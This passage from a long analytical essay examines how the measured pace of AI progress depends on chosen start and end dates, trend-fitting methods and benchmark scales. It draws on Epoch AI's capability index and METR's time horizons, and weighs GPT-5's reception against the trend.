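Choosing the best-known model as the starting point can also affect the result. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and a smaller model, o1-mini. o1-preview was more prominent, but o1-mini scored higher, at 136.4 against 135.2. Starting from o1-mini lowers the rate up to December from 27 to 22 points a year. That is still very fast, partly because o1-preview was an early version of o1. As with ChatGPT and GPT-4, OpenAI released two stages of its work a few months apart, so a rate based only on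 those months leaves out most of the time the work took.

### Why people begin to watch when they do

People usually start following AI because something striking has happened, such as the launch of a new kind of product or a large jump in ability, so their starting dates aren't random. Their estimate of the pace can be too high if the period they measure includes the jump, or too low if it starts just afterward.

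GPT-4's launch on 14 March 2023 shows how starting a day later can cut the measured rate of progress to a tenth. Suppose two people both compare their first system with Claude 3 Opus at the end of February 2024. One began paying attention the day before the launch, when ChatGPT still ran on GPT-3.5, so that person's comparison includes the jump to GPT-4. It gives a gain of 8.0 points in 353 days, or about 8 points a year. The other began a day later because of the excitement over GPT-4 and had never used anything older. That person's baseline is GPT-4, so the comparison leaves out the jump and gives 0.8 points a year.

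ChatGPT was unusual because it attracted attention without moving the frontier. People noticed it because anyone could talk to the model for free, and the jump in scores came later, with GPT-4, inside the new users' window. For people who started paying attention when GPT-4 came out, the jump should fall before their window. It isn't clear which group is larger. ChatGPT had 100 million users before GPT-4 came out, but many of them may not have paid for the new model, and so may not have seen the jump themselves.

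The choice of end date can be just as selective, because people tend to ask how fast AI is moving just after a big release or after a long gap without one. To see how much this matters, suppose a new model takes the lead every seven weeks and adds 2 points, or about 15 points a year.

- If the window opens just before one release and closes just after the next, it contains two releases and only seven weeks. The rate comes out at 30 points a year.
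- If it opens just after one release and closes just before the next, it contains no releases, and the rate is zero.
- If it opens just before one release and closes just after the seventh one following it, it contains eight releases in 49 weeks. The rate is 17 points a year.

A window that starts just before one release and ends just after another contains one more step than it has intervals between steps. Counting every step therefore overstates the rate of progress, by 100% for a single interval and by about 14% for seven. Measuring from the first model's release to the last one's, and counting the first model as the baseline rather than as a step, avoids this error because the number of steps then equals the number of intervals.

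The first model still has to be chosen, and one way to keep an exciting release from affecting that choice is to use dates unrelated to AI, such as 1 January. In Epoch AI's extended table, the best score among released models rose by 7.2 points in 2023, 16.5 in 2024 and 11.7 in 2025. These figures are much closer together than those in the table of observers, although each still covers only a year and depends on a few releases. OpenAI released o1 two weeks before the end of 2024. If it had released the model three weeks later, the gain would have been 10.6 points in 2024 and 17.6 in 2025, making 2025 look like the faster year.

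It therefore helps to repeat the calculation with the start and end moved by a few months. If the result stays roughly the same, the dates probably don't matter much. If it changes from 25 to 7, the answer depends more on the dates than on the technology. Reporting the range is more honest than picking the date that seems most natural, because that is usually the date of a famous release.

### Comparing generations by time as well as size

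People often compare the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and conclude that progress is slowing if the later step looks smaller. But the steps took different amounts of time. For a measure that grows by multiples, like METR's time horizon, the natural way to include time is the doubling time:

doubling time = time between releases ÷ number of doublings

The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the increase, so an 8-fold increase is three doublings. On METR's original set of tasks, the horizon grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which is 5.2 doublings in 1,020 days. From GPT-4 to GPT-5 it grew 26-fold, which is 4.7 doublings in 877 days. The later increase was smaller, but the doubling time was slightly shorter, at 187 days instead of 198. Epoch AI regards both increases as consistent with the longer trend. The horizons are too uncertain for an 11-day difference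 to be evidence of a change in pace.

The revised set of tasks gives a different picture, but the evidence is not equal for both steps. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) explains that it has no new estimate for GPT-3 because running the model on the new set would have required significant changes to the software that lets a model use tools.

| Step | Days | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
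| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 1,020 | 36-fold, doubling in 198 days | 23-fold, doubling in 224 days (with the original estimate for GPT-3) |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 877 | 26-fold, doubling in 187 days | 61-fold, doubling in 148 days |

The pace was nearly the same in both generations on the original tasks. The doubling time on the revised tasks was about a third shorter in the second generation, though part of that difference comes from mixing old and new estimates.

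The estimate for the later step doesn't have this problem, since METR tested both GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the new tasks, but it is still imprecise. The intervals are 1.6 to 6.9 minutes for GPT-4 and 117 to 480 minutes for GPT-5. Combining opposite ends of the two intervals gives doubling times from 107 to 215 days, a range that includes all the other figures in the table except 224. METR's March 2026 correction matters less. Even if it lowered GPT-5's horizon by the full 20% and left GPT-4's unchanged, the doubling time would rise only from 148 to 156 days.

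Dividing by time also makes the result depend less on what companies call their models. If OpenAI had called o3 "GPT-5", the leap from GPT-4 on METR's original tasks would have been 17-fold instead of 26-fold, and people might well have been even more disappointed. But o3 came out almost four months before the actual GPT-5, so the doubling time would still have been 187 days.

The long wait for GPT-4 affects how one interprets both steps. By one outside estimate, OpenAI trained GPT-4 for about six months, starting around February 2022. The 34 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4 would then divide into roughly 21 months before training began, six months of training, and seven months between the end of training and release. The safety work before the launch can explain only the last seven months.

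Observers have suggested several reasons for the other 21 months:

- OpenAI was busy turning GPT-3 into a product and had no serious competitor, so it had little reason to hurry out a successor.
- It had to build new computing facilities to train a much larger model and to serve GPT-3 to customers.
- It discovered that its models had seen too little text for their size, and turned from making them bigger to training them better. InstructGPT and the GPT-3.5 models came out of this period.
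- It tried something that failed and never said so.

One weakness of the idea about training text is that the best-known research on it, DeepMind's work on its Chinchilla model, became public only in 2022, almost two years after GPT-3. OpenAI might have found the same thing earlier, but there is no evidence that it did. One critic also argued that a company turns to efficiency when growth has become expensive, so the change of direction would itself be a sign that progress was getting harder. The lack of competition and the need for new facilities fit the timing better, and both could be true, while the failed attempt is only a guess.

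These explanations have different implications for the underlying pace. If OpenAI could have built GPT-4 sooner but chose not to, then the 34 months understate how fast the technology could have moved, and a shorter gap before GPT-5 would reflect stronger competition rather than easier research. If OpenAI had to wait for the facilities, the delay was a necessary part of progress. The doubling times measure how fast the products improved, whatever the reason, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

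### More releases, smaller steps

The same yearly progress can arrive in a few large steps or many small ones. GPT-4 was at the top of the ECI for roughly a year. The second-longest lead was o1's, at a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that after Claude 3 Opus took the lead in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

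According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Over seven weeks, that comes to 14 × 7 ÷ 52, or just under 2 points. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was 7.2 points. At 14 points a year, an improvement of that size takes about six months and is spread across three or four successive leading models.

In the September 2026 edition of Epoch AI's scores, GPT-5.2 Pro, released on 11 December 2025, has 155.1 points, and GPT-5.5 Pro, released on 23 April 2026, has 161.7. That gain of 6.6 points in 133 days is close to what ChatGPT's users saw in the 104 days before GPT-4's release. But it came in three steps of 1.2, 2.3 and 3.2 points, so someone who compared each new model only with the last one never saw a gain even half as large as the jump to GPT-4. The comparison assumes that a point represents as much progress at 160 as at 120, but users may not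 experience it that way.

Small steps are also hard to measure. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came out 47 days after GPT-5.5 Pro. In the edition that Epoch AI used to study how long models had led, Fable 5 scored 161.0 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3. By September, new data had changed the estimates to 162.5 and 161.7, which put Fable 5 ahead. The rate between the two models was therefore −2 points a year in the earlier edition and +6 in the later one. Re-estimates can also add or remove a leader, so the number of times the lead has changed is uncertain. Even the end of GPT-4's long lead depends on a difference of less than one point.

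How long a window needs to be follows from the size of these errors. Suppose each score could easily be wrong by 3 points, which is about the margin for recent models, and that the errors are independent. The difference between two scores could then easily be wrong by about 4 points (the square root of 3² + 3²). Dividing by the length of the window gives the error in the rate:

| Window | Error in the rate |
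|---|---|
| 7 weeks | about 31 points a year |
| 6 months | about 8 points a year |
| 1 year | about 4 points a year |
| 2 years | about 2 points a year |

If a frontier moves 14 points a year, comparing two models released seven weeks apart can't establish whether progress is fast, slow or negative. A year gives a usable estimate, and two years a fairly good one. The margins of error are several times wider for the models of 2022 and 2023, so windows that start there need to be longer. But a longer window also averages over any change of pace inside it. No choice of two dates can reveal such a change, which is the reason for fitting a trend to all the releases in between.

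## Estimating the trend and testing whether it has changed

A trend fitted to all the leading models of a period depends less on any one release than a rate calculated between two dates does. But the analyst still has to choose the period and the shape of the curve, and those choices can bring back the error that fitting a trend was meant to remove.

### The line through the leading models

The first step is to sort the models by release date and keep only those that scored higher than every earlier model, a list called the running maximum. Epoch AI began its first trend analysis with 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which set a new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

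The second step is to regress the scores on the release dates, which means finding the straight line with the smallest total squared distance from the points. The slope of the line is the rate of progress, which is 10.9 points a year for these 17 models.

If a model's score is too high, a running maximum adds it to the list and can keep better models that follow off it. A running maximum also covers only the models that somebody tested. METR warns that its time horizons aren't a complete record of the most capable models, and in May 2026 it had no estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

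Three of the first four models on Epoch AI's list, Gopher, GLaM and Megatron-Turing NLG, were research models that their developers never released. The line therefore also shifts from what laboratories had built to what people could use.

### Testing for a bend

To find out whether progress sped up, Epoch AI compared the straight line with two lines joined at a break date:

score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − T)

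Here t is the release date and T is the break date. The slope is b before the break and b + c after it. Of 5,000 possible break dates, excluding the earliest and latest tenths of the period, 8 April 2024 gave the smallest squared error. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, or 1.85 times as steep.

The joined lines were bound to fit at least as well as the single one, because they can bend wherever that helps. Two standard formulas correct for this by adding a penalty for each number that the fit is free to choose:

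AIC = n × ln(RSS ÷ n) + 2k

BIC = n × ln(RSS ÷ n) + k × ln n

Lower values of the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) are better. RSS is the total squared error, n is the number of points and k is the number of fitted parameters. A straight line has two parameters (its height and its slope), and the joined lines have four. With 17 points, each extra parameter adds 2 to the AIC and about 2.8 to the BIC, so the BIC penalizes complicated models more.

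The single line had an AIC of 48.8 and a BIC of 50.4, while the joined lines had an AIC of 43.6 and a BIC of 47.0. Lower scores are better, so both measures favour the bend. Epoch AI converts the differences into odds of 13.5 to 1 on the AIC and 5.7 to 1 on the BIC. The BIC odds mean, roughly, that someone who thought both descriptions equally likely beforehand should now think the joined lines 5.7 times as likely.

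Epoch AI then checked how much the result depended on which models happened to be in the data, using a method called the bootstrap. A computer draws a new list of the same length from the original at random, so that some models appear twice and others not at all, and repeats the analysis on it. In 2,000 such lists of leading models, the joined lines won on the AIC 90% of the time and on the BIC about 80% of the time. Epoch AI also redrew the whole dataset and worked out the leading models afresh each time, which gave these 90% intervals:

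| Quantity | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Slope before the break | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
| Slope after the break | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
| Speed-up | 1.85 times | 1.3 to 3.1 times |
| Break date | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

The entire interval for the speed-up is above 1, so the analysis supports an acceleration, though it could be modest or very large. The date is much less certain. The same method applied to METR's time horizons gave a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in October 2024.

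### What 17 points can establish

Only six of the 17 points come before the break, and four of those fall within 97 days in the winter of 2021–22. The other two are GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, released almost a year apart. The early slope therefore depends on four old models with very uncertain scores and two later ones.

Epoch AI usually excludes models from before 2023, but it relaxed that rule for this analysis. It found that the extra data hardly changed the models' rankings and that its conclusions were much the same without the early models. If anything, the early models make the acceleration look smaller. The best score rose by 14.6 points in the 97 days from Gopher to GPT-3.5, which steepens the first line. It then rose by only 4.2 points a year until the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, and by 16.6 points a year from there to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025.

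The search for a break date is a more serious problem. A search over 5,000 dates will often find one at which random scatter looks like a bend, yet the choice of date counts as only one extra parameter in the formulas. The acceleration could also have been gradual, and Epoch AI left a comparison with smooth exponential growth for later work.

We can check both points with the same 17 scores. The third row of the table below counts the date as three free choices instead of one, which is only a rough allowance for having searched for the date. The fourth row shows the fit of a smooth quadratic curve, whose slope rises steadily from about 6 points a year to about 16.

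| Description | Free choices | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 2 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Two joined lines | 4 | 43.6 | 47.0 |
| Two joined lines, with a heavier penalty for the search | 6 | 47.6 | 52.7 |
| Smooth curve | 3 | 46.1 | 48.6 |

The smooth curve beats the straight line on both criteria, so the evidence for acceleration doesn't depend on the search for a break date. The evidence for a sudden break does depend on it, because the joined lines rank first with the standard penalty but fall behind the smooth curve with the heavier one. With the heavier penalty, they also fall behind the straight line on the BIC.

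One doubtful score may also have affected the date. Epoch AI's first analysis gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, dated May 2024, 132.3 points, which was 4 more than any earlier model. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, the May version has 127.2 points and the September 2024 version has 132.7. The first analysis may have included some of the September version's results in the May version's score. With 127.2 points, the May version wouldn't have set a record, and there would have been one less early sign of faster progress.

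### Epoch's second test

The second analysis, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), answered several of these objections. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. It compared how well eight curves fit each measure, including a straight line, a line with a break at the best-fitting date, a quadratic, an exponential, and a hyperbola, which would rise to infinity at a finite date.

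Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted results they hadn't been fitted to. It fitted each curve to the data up to a given date, measured how far the curve's predictions for the next six months were from the actual scores, then moved the date forward and repeated the test. A curve that bends to follow random scatter usually predicts new scores badly, so there is less need for a formula to penalise it.

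The team also prepared the data in several ways, and the main conclusions stayed the same. One version estimated a value for every day by drawing straight lines between records. Without this, a period with many releases gets more weight and can look like faster progress.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. Overall, separate lines for reasoning models and all other models described the data best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. But several other accelerating curves also did well on each measure, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

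WeirdML showed no acceleration, as a single straight line fitted its results best. Epoch AI suggests that this is because WeirdML gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't trained for. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. The other three measures consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. This lets developers train models on these tasks by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns from those marked correct. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to mark.

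Predicting later scores that were left out of the fit didn't remove hindsight altogether. The people who divided models into reasoning and non-reasoning already knew that reasoning models had done well, and nobody fitting a trend in June 2024 would have made that division.

### What a split by model type assumes

Epoch AI updated the analysis in September 2026. It fitted one line to the 13 reasoning models that had set a record since September 2024 and another to the 10 non-reasoning models that had set one since GPT-4. The line for reasoning models rises by 14 points a year, and the other by 6. When the first reasoning models came out, their line was 4.7 points higher, which is about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

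The comparison assumes that the slower line shows what would have happened without reasoning models. That is doubtful, because developers had a strong incentive to move people and computing power to the new method once it worked. The last five of the 10 models on the slower line also came out after o1-mini, and each scored lower than the best reasoning model available at the time, so they don't describe the frontier.

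The labels are also rough. Epoch AI counts every model up to GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as non-reasoning, apart from seven exceptions, and every later model as reasoning, so after that month the label depends only on release date. Epoch AI also notes that several changes came at about the same time, including more reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer, so the "reasoning" label covers all of them.

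The scores also suggest that progress sped up among models without reasoning. The best score among them rose from 126.2 points in March 2023 to 130.0 in June 2024, or 3 points a year, and then to 137.6 in February 2025, or 11 points a year. Errors in the scores could account for much of the difference. Still, the bend that Epoch AI first found came five months before the first reasoning model, and even its 90% interval ended more than three weeks before that model. A fit made of joined lines can't jump, so it may place a bend early to fit a later jump. But other changes may have begun to speed up progress before reasoning models took over.

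Since then, the record on the index has risen at a steady pace, by 14.8 points a year from the first reasoning models to GPT-5 and by 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. In these data, the pace increased once, during 2024, and has not kept increasing. These figures use the older method of calculating the index, which Epoch AI replaced with a new statistical model on 4 November 2026, according to its *Our latest work*. Epoch AI says the new model gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

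### When analysts repeat the newcomer's mistake

METR's doubling times depend heavily on the first year included in the calculation. In January 2026, METR reported three doubling times and compared them with the results on its original set of tasks.

| Start of the period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Growth per year, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
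| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The revised 2019 figure still uses the original estimates for models from before 2023. The 131-day estimate has a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days. METR didn't publish an interval for the 89-day estimate, which is based on the shortest period and the fewest models.

The period from 2024 follows a long pause in growth. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and the version OpenAI released that November had 3.6. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025 with a horizon of 320 minutes. If the doubling time is calculated from just two models, ending with Claude Opus 4.5, it depends on the starting model. It is 151 days from the March version of GPT-4 and 116 days from the November version, although those two were almost equally capable. From GPT-4o, released in May 2024 with a horizon of about 5 minutes,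 it is 93 days.

An analyst who starts the calculation in 2024 makes the same mistake as someone who first noticed AI through ChatGPT. Both count a gain but leave out some of the time before it. The ChatGPT user omits the months when GPT-3.5 already existed, and the analyst omits the months when GPT-4's successors hardly improved on it.

If the pace really changed in 2024, it makes sense to start the fit late, because including older data would make the current pace look too slow. Extending the old trend from GPT-4, with a doubling every 196 days, helps estimate how much of the faster rate was catching up. When GPT-4o came out, the frontier was well behind that trend, with a horizon that METR measured at about 5 minutes, compared with 16 on the trend. By November 2025 it was well ahead, at 320 minutes compared with 114.

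The time horizon doubled six times between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5. The old pace accounts for just under three of those doublings, catching up to the old trend for about 1.7, and progress beyond it for the remaining 1.5. By this estimate, more than half of the apparent extra speed after May 2024 made up for the pause before it. Progress also seems to have become faster than the old pace, but the evidence isn't conclusive. If GPT-4's real horizon was at the top of METR's interval, 6.9 minutes, the old trend would have reached about 225 minutes by November 2025, which is within the interval for Claude Opus 4.5.

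Joined lines reduce this problem because the second has to start where the first ends. A separate line from 2024 can start far below the old trend, so all the catching up counts as faster progress. This may be one reason Epoch AI's method found an acceleration of only 40% in METR's original data, while the doubling time measured from 2024 is almost 50% shorter than the one measured from 2019.

Other analysts have drawn firmer conclusions from the short period. The first version of METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), said only that the trend "may have accelerated in 2024". *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a forum post on the January 2026 figures, considered the faster trend, previously speculation from six data points, to be confirmed. But it predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027.

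### How later corrections affect METR's trend

The curve-fitting mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 had made growth look slightly too fast. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the mistake tended to lower horizon estimates for weak models and raise them for strong ones.

The same analysis also covered errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people. For tasks that nobody had completed under timed conditions, about four-fifths of METR's estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. The longest estimates are probably too high, just as the highest scores in a list are often partly luck. Correcting for this might lower the strongest models' horizons by about 30%, though anything from 0% to 60% is possible.

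Errors of this size affect the trend less than the choice of start date does. If Claude Opus 4.5's horizon were 30% lower, the doubling time since GPT-4o would be 102 days instead of 93. Moving the start back to GPT-4 makes the doubling time 151 days.

METR's newest result, for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, is beyond the range METR considers reliable, so it can't show whether growth in 2026 is faster or slower than the earlier trend.

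The shape of the curve is also in dispute. METR found in 2025 that steady exponential growth fitted its data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, but those data ended in March of that year. Epoch AI's April 2026 report found that growth had been faster than exponential since 2023. A forum post, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argues that the data are too weak to distinguish between growth curves. These positions are compatible if the data can show that growth was recently faster but not which curve it follows. Forecasts several years ahead would then differ widely between curves that fit the past equally well.

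### Acceleration depends on the scale

Epoch AI says that the size of an ECI slope has no meaning in itself but that a change in slope does. Doubling every score would double both slopes and leave the speed-up at 1.85, but stretching only part of the scale would change it. If a point above 127 represented only about half as much progress as a point below 127, the slope after April 2024 would be equivalent to about 8 of the lower points a year, and the acceleration would disappear.

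*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes this objection to capability measures in general. It compares the ECI to an IQ scale, on which a step from 115 to 130 needn't be the same increase in ability as one from 85 to 100. It also points out that the choice of benchmarks depends on what models can do at the time. The acceleration in both the ECI and METR's time horizons may therefore come from a flaw they share.

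Agreement between the ECI and METR's measure partly answers the objection about scale, because the ECI estimates a task's difficulty from AI results and METR's measure uses human working time. Ho and colleagues list detecting rapid accelerations among the uses of their method. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the measures were unrelated. Both contain many programming and reasoning problems whose answers a computer can mark, and developers trained models heavily on such problems from 2024 on. WeirdML, where this training probably helped least, is the one measure that shows no acceleration.

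The acceleration may be real in programming and mathematics, which are the focus of the evidence, but it doesn't show that progress sped up in everything people use AI for.

### A second acceleration in 2026?

Claude Mythos Preview started a new argument about the pace of AI progress in the spring of 2026. Todd reported in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's own version of the ECI showed about six months of progress in two months. Outside estimates put the model roughly on trend on Epoch AI's version. Todd's best guess was that the results differed because Anthropic's index contains more programming and work with software tools.

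He considered several explanations. The result could be a fluke, Anthropic could be catching up with its rivals, or the company could have used an unusually large amount of computing power. Models might also have learned general skills that carry over to longer tasks, or AI might be speeding up Anthropic's research. He thought the first two were more plausible. He cited an outside estimate that researchers were about 1.6 times as productive with AI, and calculated that this would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast because research also needs computing power.

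It is unclear whether the training run was unusually large. *Over eight months of progress in two* guesses that it took about 10^27 calculations, roughly in line with the long-term trend for the largest training runs. It could still have been a jump above Anthropic's own trend. If so, later models might improve more slowly as the company's computing power returned to that trend.

METR's November estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic had about doubled is the strongest evidence for a second acceleration, and it is more recent than Todd's article. According to Globaia's summary, METR cautioned that the public has to rely on METR's judgment much more than would be ideal. The steady rate on the ECI up to June 2026 neither confirms nor refutes the estimate, because the ECI covers released models from all companies and the data end months earlier.

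### Attention as a cause of faster progress

Public attention may have changed the actual rate of AI progress, as well as distorting perceptions of it in ways that dates and measurements can correct. ChatGPT's success brought AI companies money, customers and competitors, which could have made research faster. If so, people's belief that AI was speeding up helped to speed it up. The timing is consistent with this, since Epoch AI's whole interval for the break date falls after ChatGPT's launch, and any effect would have been delayed by the time it takes to build new computing facilities.

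Spending on AI has grown rapidly since ChatGPT launched. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its spending has increased about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. According to Todd, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) cites another Epoch AI estimate, that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. But the figures for Anthropic start in 2023 and those for revenue in 2024, so they can't show whether spending grew faster after ChatGPT launched than before.

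Estimates of training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, do cover both periods. Epoch AI lists them beside METR's time horizons:

| Step | Increase in training compute | Increase per year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (May 2020) to GPT-4 (March 2023) | 68-fold | 4.5-fold |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3-fold | 1.6-fold |
| GPT-4 to Grok 4 (July 2025) | 24-fold | 3.9-fold |

GPT-4 finished training before ChatGPT came out, so the boom didn't affect the first row. Grok 4, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had the largest training run in the list. Even if we measure up to Grok 4, training compute didn't grow faster after 2022 than before, and the compute for OpenAI's flagship models grew much more slowly. The largest run didn't produce the best model, since OpenAI's o3-pro, released a month before Grok 4, had a higher ECI score.

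These figures are rough because Epoch AI's interval for GPT-4 runs from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25 calculations. At the bottom of the interval, the yearly increase would have been 3.2-fold before GPT-4 and 5.9-fold from then up to Grok 4. At the top, it would have fallen from 5.9-fold to 2.9-fold. The figures are therefore compatible with either a rise or a fall in the growth rate, and they do not support the claim that attention led to bigger training runs, which then made progress faster.

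Attention may have kept the growth rate of training compute from falling rather than raised it. When a training run costs several times more each year, a small research company soon can't afford it, and investors might not have paid for it without ChatGPT's success. The trend before 2022 can't show whether this happened, because it doesn't show how long the growth would have lasted without the added attention.

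Money could also have paid for things like more researchers and more experiments, which the size of the final training run doesn't reflect. Methods certainly improved a lot. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, used less than a quarter as much training compute as the original GPT-4, but its time horizon on METR's original tasks was almost eight times as long. The comparison may exaggerate the gain, because a developer can use what it learns from larger models to train a smaller one.

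Scaling up reinforcement learning let developers speed up progress for a while with little extra compute. In its estimate for Grok 4, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's o3 used about a tenth as much compute for reinforcement learning as for its main training. When reinforcement learning is 1% of total training compute, increasing it tenfold raises the total by only 9%. When it is 50%, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. If much of the acceleration came from this scaling, it could fade as reinforcement learning takes up more of the compute budget. The post on METR's January figures gives the same reason for expecting a slowdown.

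Competition is harder to assess. The first four models on Epoch AI's list of leaders came from four different groups of developers, all before ChatGPT, so OpenAI already had capable rivals in research, but it lacked competition in products. Public attention brought that competition, which gave companies a reason to shorten their release lags. Shorter lags probably explain only part of the acceleration, though. Cutting the lag from seven months to one over two years would make progress look 25% faster, while Epoch AI's first analysis found that progress was 85% faster.

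### Separating the two effects

To find out whether attention changed only the impression of progress, researchers need months in which public interest and the performance of the best models diverged. In the year after GPT-4's release, from March 2023 to February 2024, for example, the highest score on the ECI rose by less than a point while AI was constantly in the news. People's impressions followed attention if they thought AI was improving very fast that year and no faster in late 2024, when the scores began to climb quickly, and followed the models if their estimates of the speed rose only in late 2024. The monthly survey of metaphors for AI covered much of the period but had no question about speed, and a survey conducted now would depend on people's memories.

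A fitted trend can't show whether attention also caused research to speed up. Dividing the gains in each period into those from more computing power and those from better methods would help. If models trained with equal amounts of compute improved at the same rate before and after 2022, while total compute grew faster, money would be the likelier explanation. If equal amounts of compute began to give much better results in 2024, the new training methods would explain more of the speedup, though the boom could have paid for the experiments that led to them.

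Comparing developers would help with that problem. If money speeds up research, the companies whose budgets grew most should improve faster some months later. But investors also give more money to companies that are already improving, so a correlation alone would prove little. Better evidence would come from changes in computing power that had nothing to do with a company's progress, such as a data centre that opened a year late because the local grid couldn't supply it. If similar companies without such a delay improved more during that year, we could use the difference to estimate how much extra computing power speeds up progress.

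## Judging a new release against the trend

A fitted trend gives an estimate of how well a new model would score if the pace of progress hadn't changed. On release day, one can compare the model with that estimate instead of with the publicity around it. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored close to the same straight line on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), but the publicity around them was very different. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, several publications suggested that AI progress was slowing down. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra the beginning of the "AGI era" when it came out in September 2026.

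### A procedure for release day

Part of the work comes before anyone sees the scores.

1. Write down the trend's value for the release date and a 90% prediction interval around it, and note which edition of the measure they come from. Somebody who sees the score first can usually find a trend that it confirms or breaks.
2. Compare the new model with the one that led a fixed time earlier, such as a year. A comparison with last month's rival covers only a month of progress.
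3. Check who ran the tests, which tools the model had, how many attempts it got and whether anyone left out some of the tasks.
4. Add the new score to the data, fit the line again and change the estimated pace by as much as the slope moves.
5. Write down which later scores would show that the pace really has changed.

A prediction interval is the range in which the next record-setting model should fall nine times out of ten if the old trend continues. The usual formula for a straight line gives the distance from the predicted score to either end:

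half-width = t × s × √(1 + 1/n + d²/S)

Here s is the typical distance of past models from the line, n is the number of those models, d is the time from their average release date to the new release, and S is the sum of the squared distances of their release dates from that average. The multiplier t comes from a standard table and is about 1.8 for 13 models and 2.35 for five. Under the square root, the 1 allows for the new model's own scatter, 1/n for uncertainty about the line's height, and d²/S for uncertainty about its slope, which matters more the further ahead the prediction is.

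New releases will occasionally fall outside their intervals even when the pace of progress hasn't changed. Nine models set a record on the ECI in the twelve months to 9 June 2026. If each had a 10% chance of falling outside its interval, independently of the others, the chance of at least one doing so was 61%.

The interval also applies only to models that set a record. Most new models don't, and one that doesn't isn't by itself evidence of a slowdown. A record that stands for half a year would be better evidence, because the trend line rises by about 7 points in that time.

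### GPT-5 and the case for a slowdown

Obsolete collected the headlines that followed GPT-5's release. New Scientist wrote that the model's modest gains suggested progress was slowing, the New Yorker asked what would happen if AI didn't get much better than this, and the Financial Times asked whether AI was hitting a wall.

The sceptics had real evidence. In *GPT-5*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford reported that GPT-5 scored below Claude Opus 4.1 on SWE-bench Verified and failed to beat xAI's Grok 4 on two sets of abstract puzzles. On PhD-level science questions it was about level with its rivals from Google and xAI. Daniel Litt, a mathematician who tests models, didn't notice an improvement in its mathematics. On the ECI, GPT-5 is only 2.5 points ahead of OpenAI's o3-pro and 3.1 ahead of Grok 4, both less than two months older.

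OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also raised expectations by saying that GPT-5 scared him and that using it was like having a PhD advisor on any topic. The model's name raised expectations too. According to Wildeford, people associated each half-step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.5 with a tenfold increase in effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better methods). So they could expect GPT-5 to be another, much larger model, which it probably wasn't. People who had doubted that developers would keep improving models mainly by making them bigger had a good argument.

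At launch, OpenAI withdrew its older models without warning, technical faults appeared, and users couldn't easily tell which model was answering them. These problems explain some of the disappointment, but they aren't evidence of how fast the technology was improving.

GPT-5 wasn't the best system OpenAI had when it launched. A reader's comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, quotes a pre-launch message in which OpenAI said it had a model that performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, but didn't plan to release anything that capable for many months. A small improvement between released products could therefore hide a larger one inside the company.

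Obsolete objected to judging GPT-5 by its recent rivals and compared it with GPT-4 instead. In the 29 months between the two releases, the score on a composite of leading benchmarks rose from 25 to 69 out of 100, and the price of processing a million tokens fell from $37.50 to $3.44. This answers the claim that GPT-5 was hardly better than GPT-4, but progress could still have slowed towards the end of that period.

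### Where GPT-5 fell on the trend

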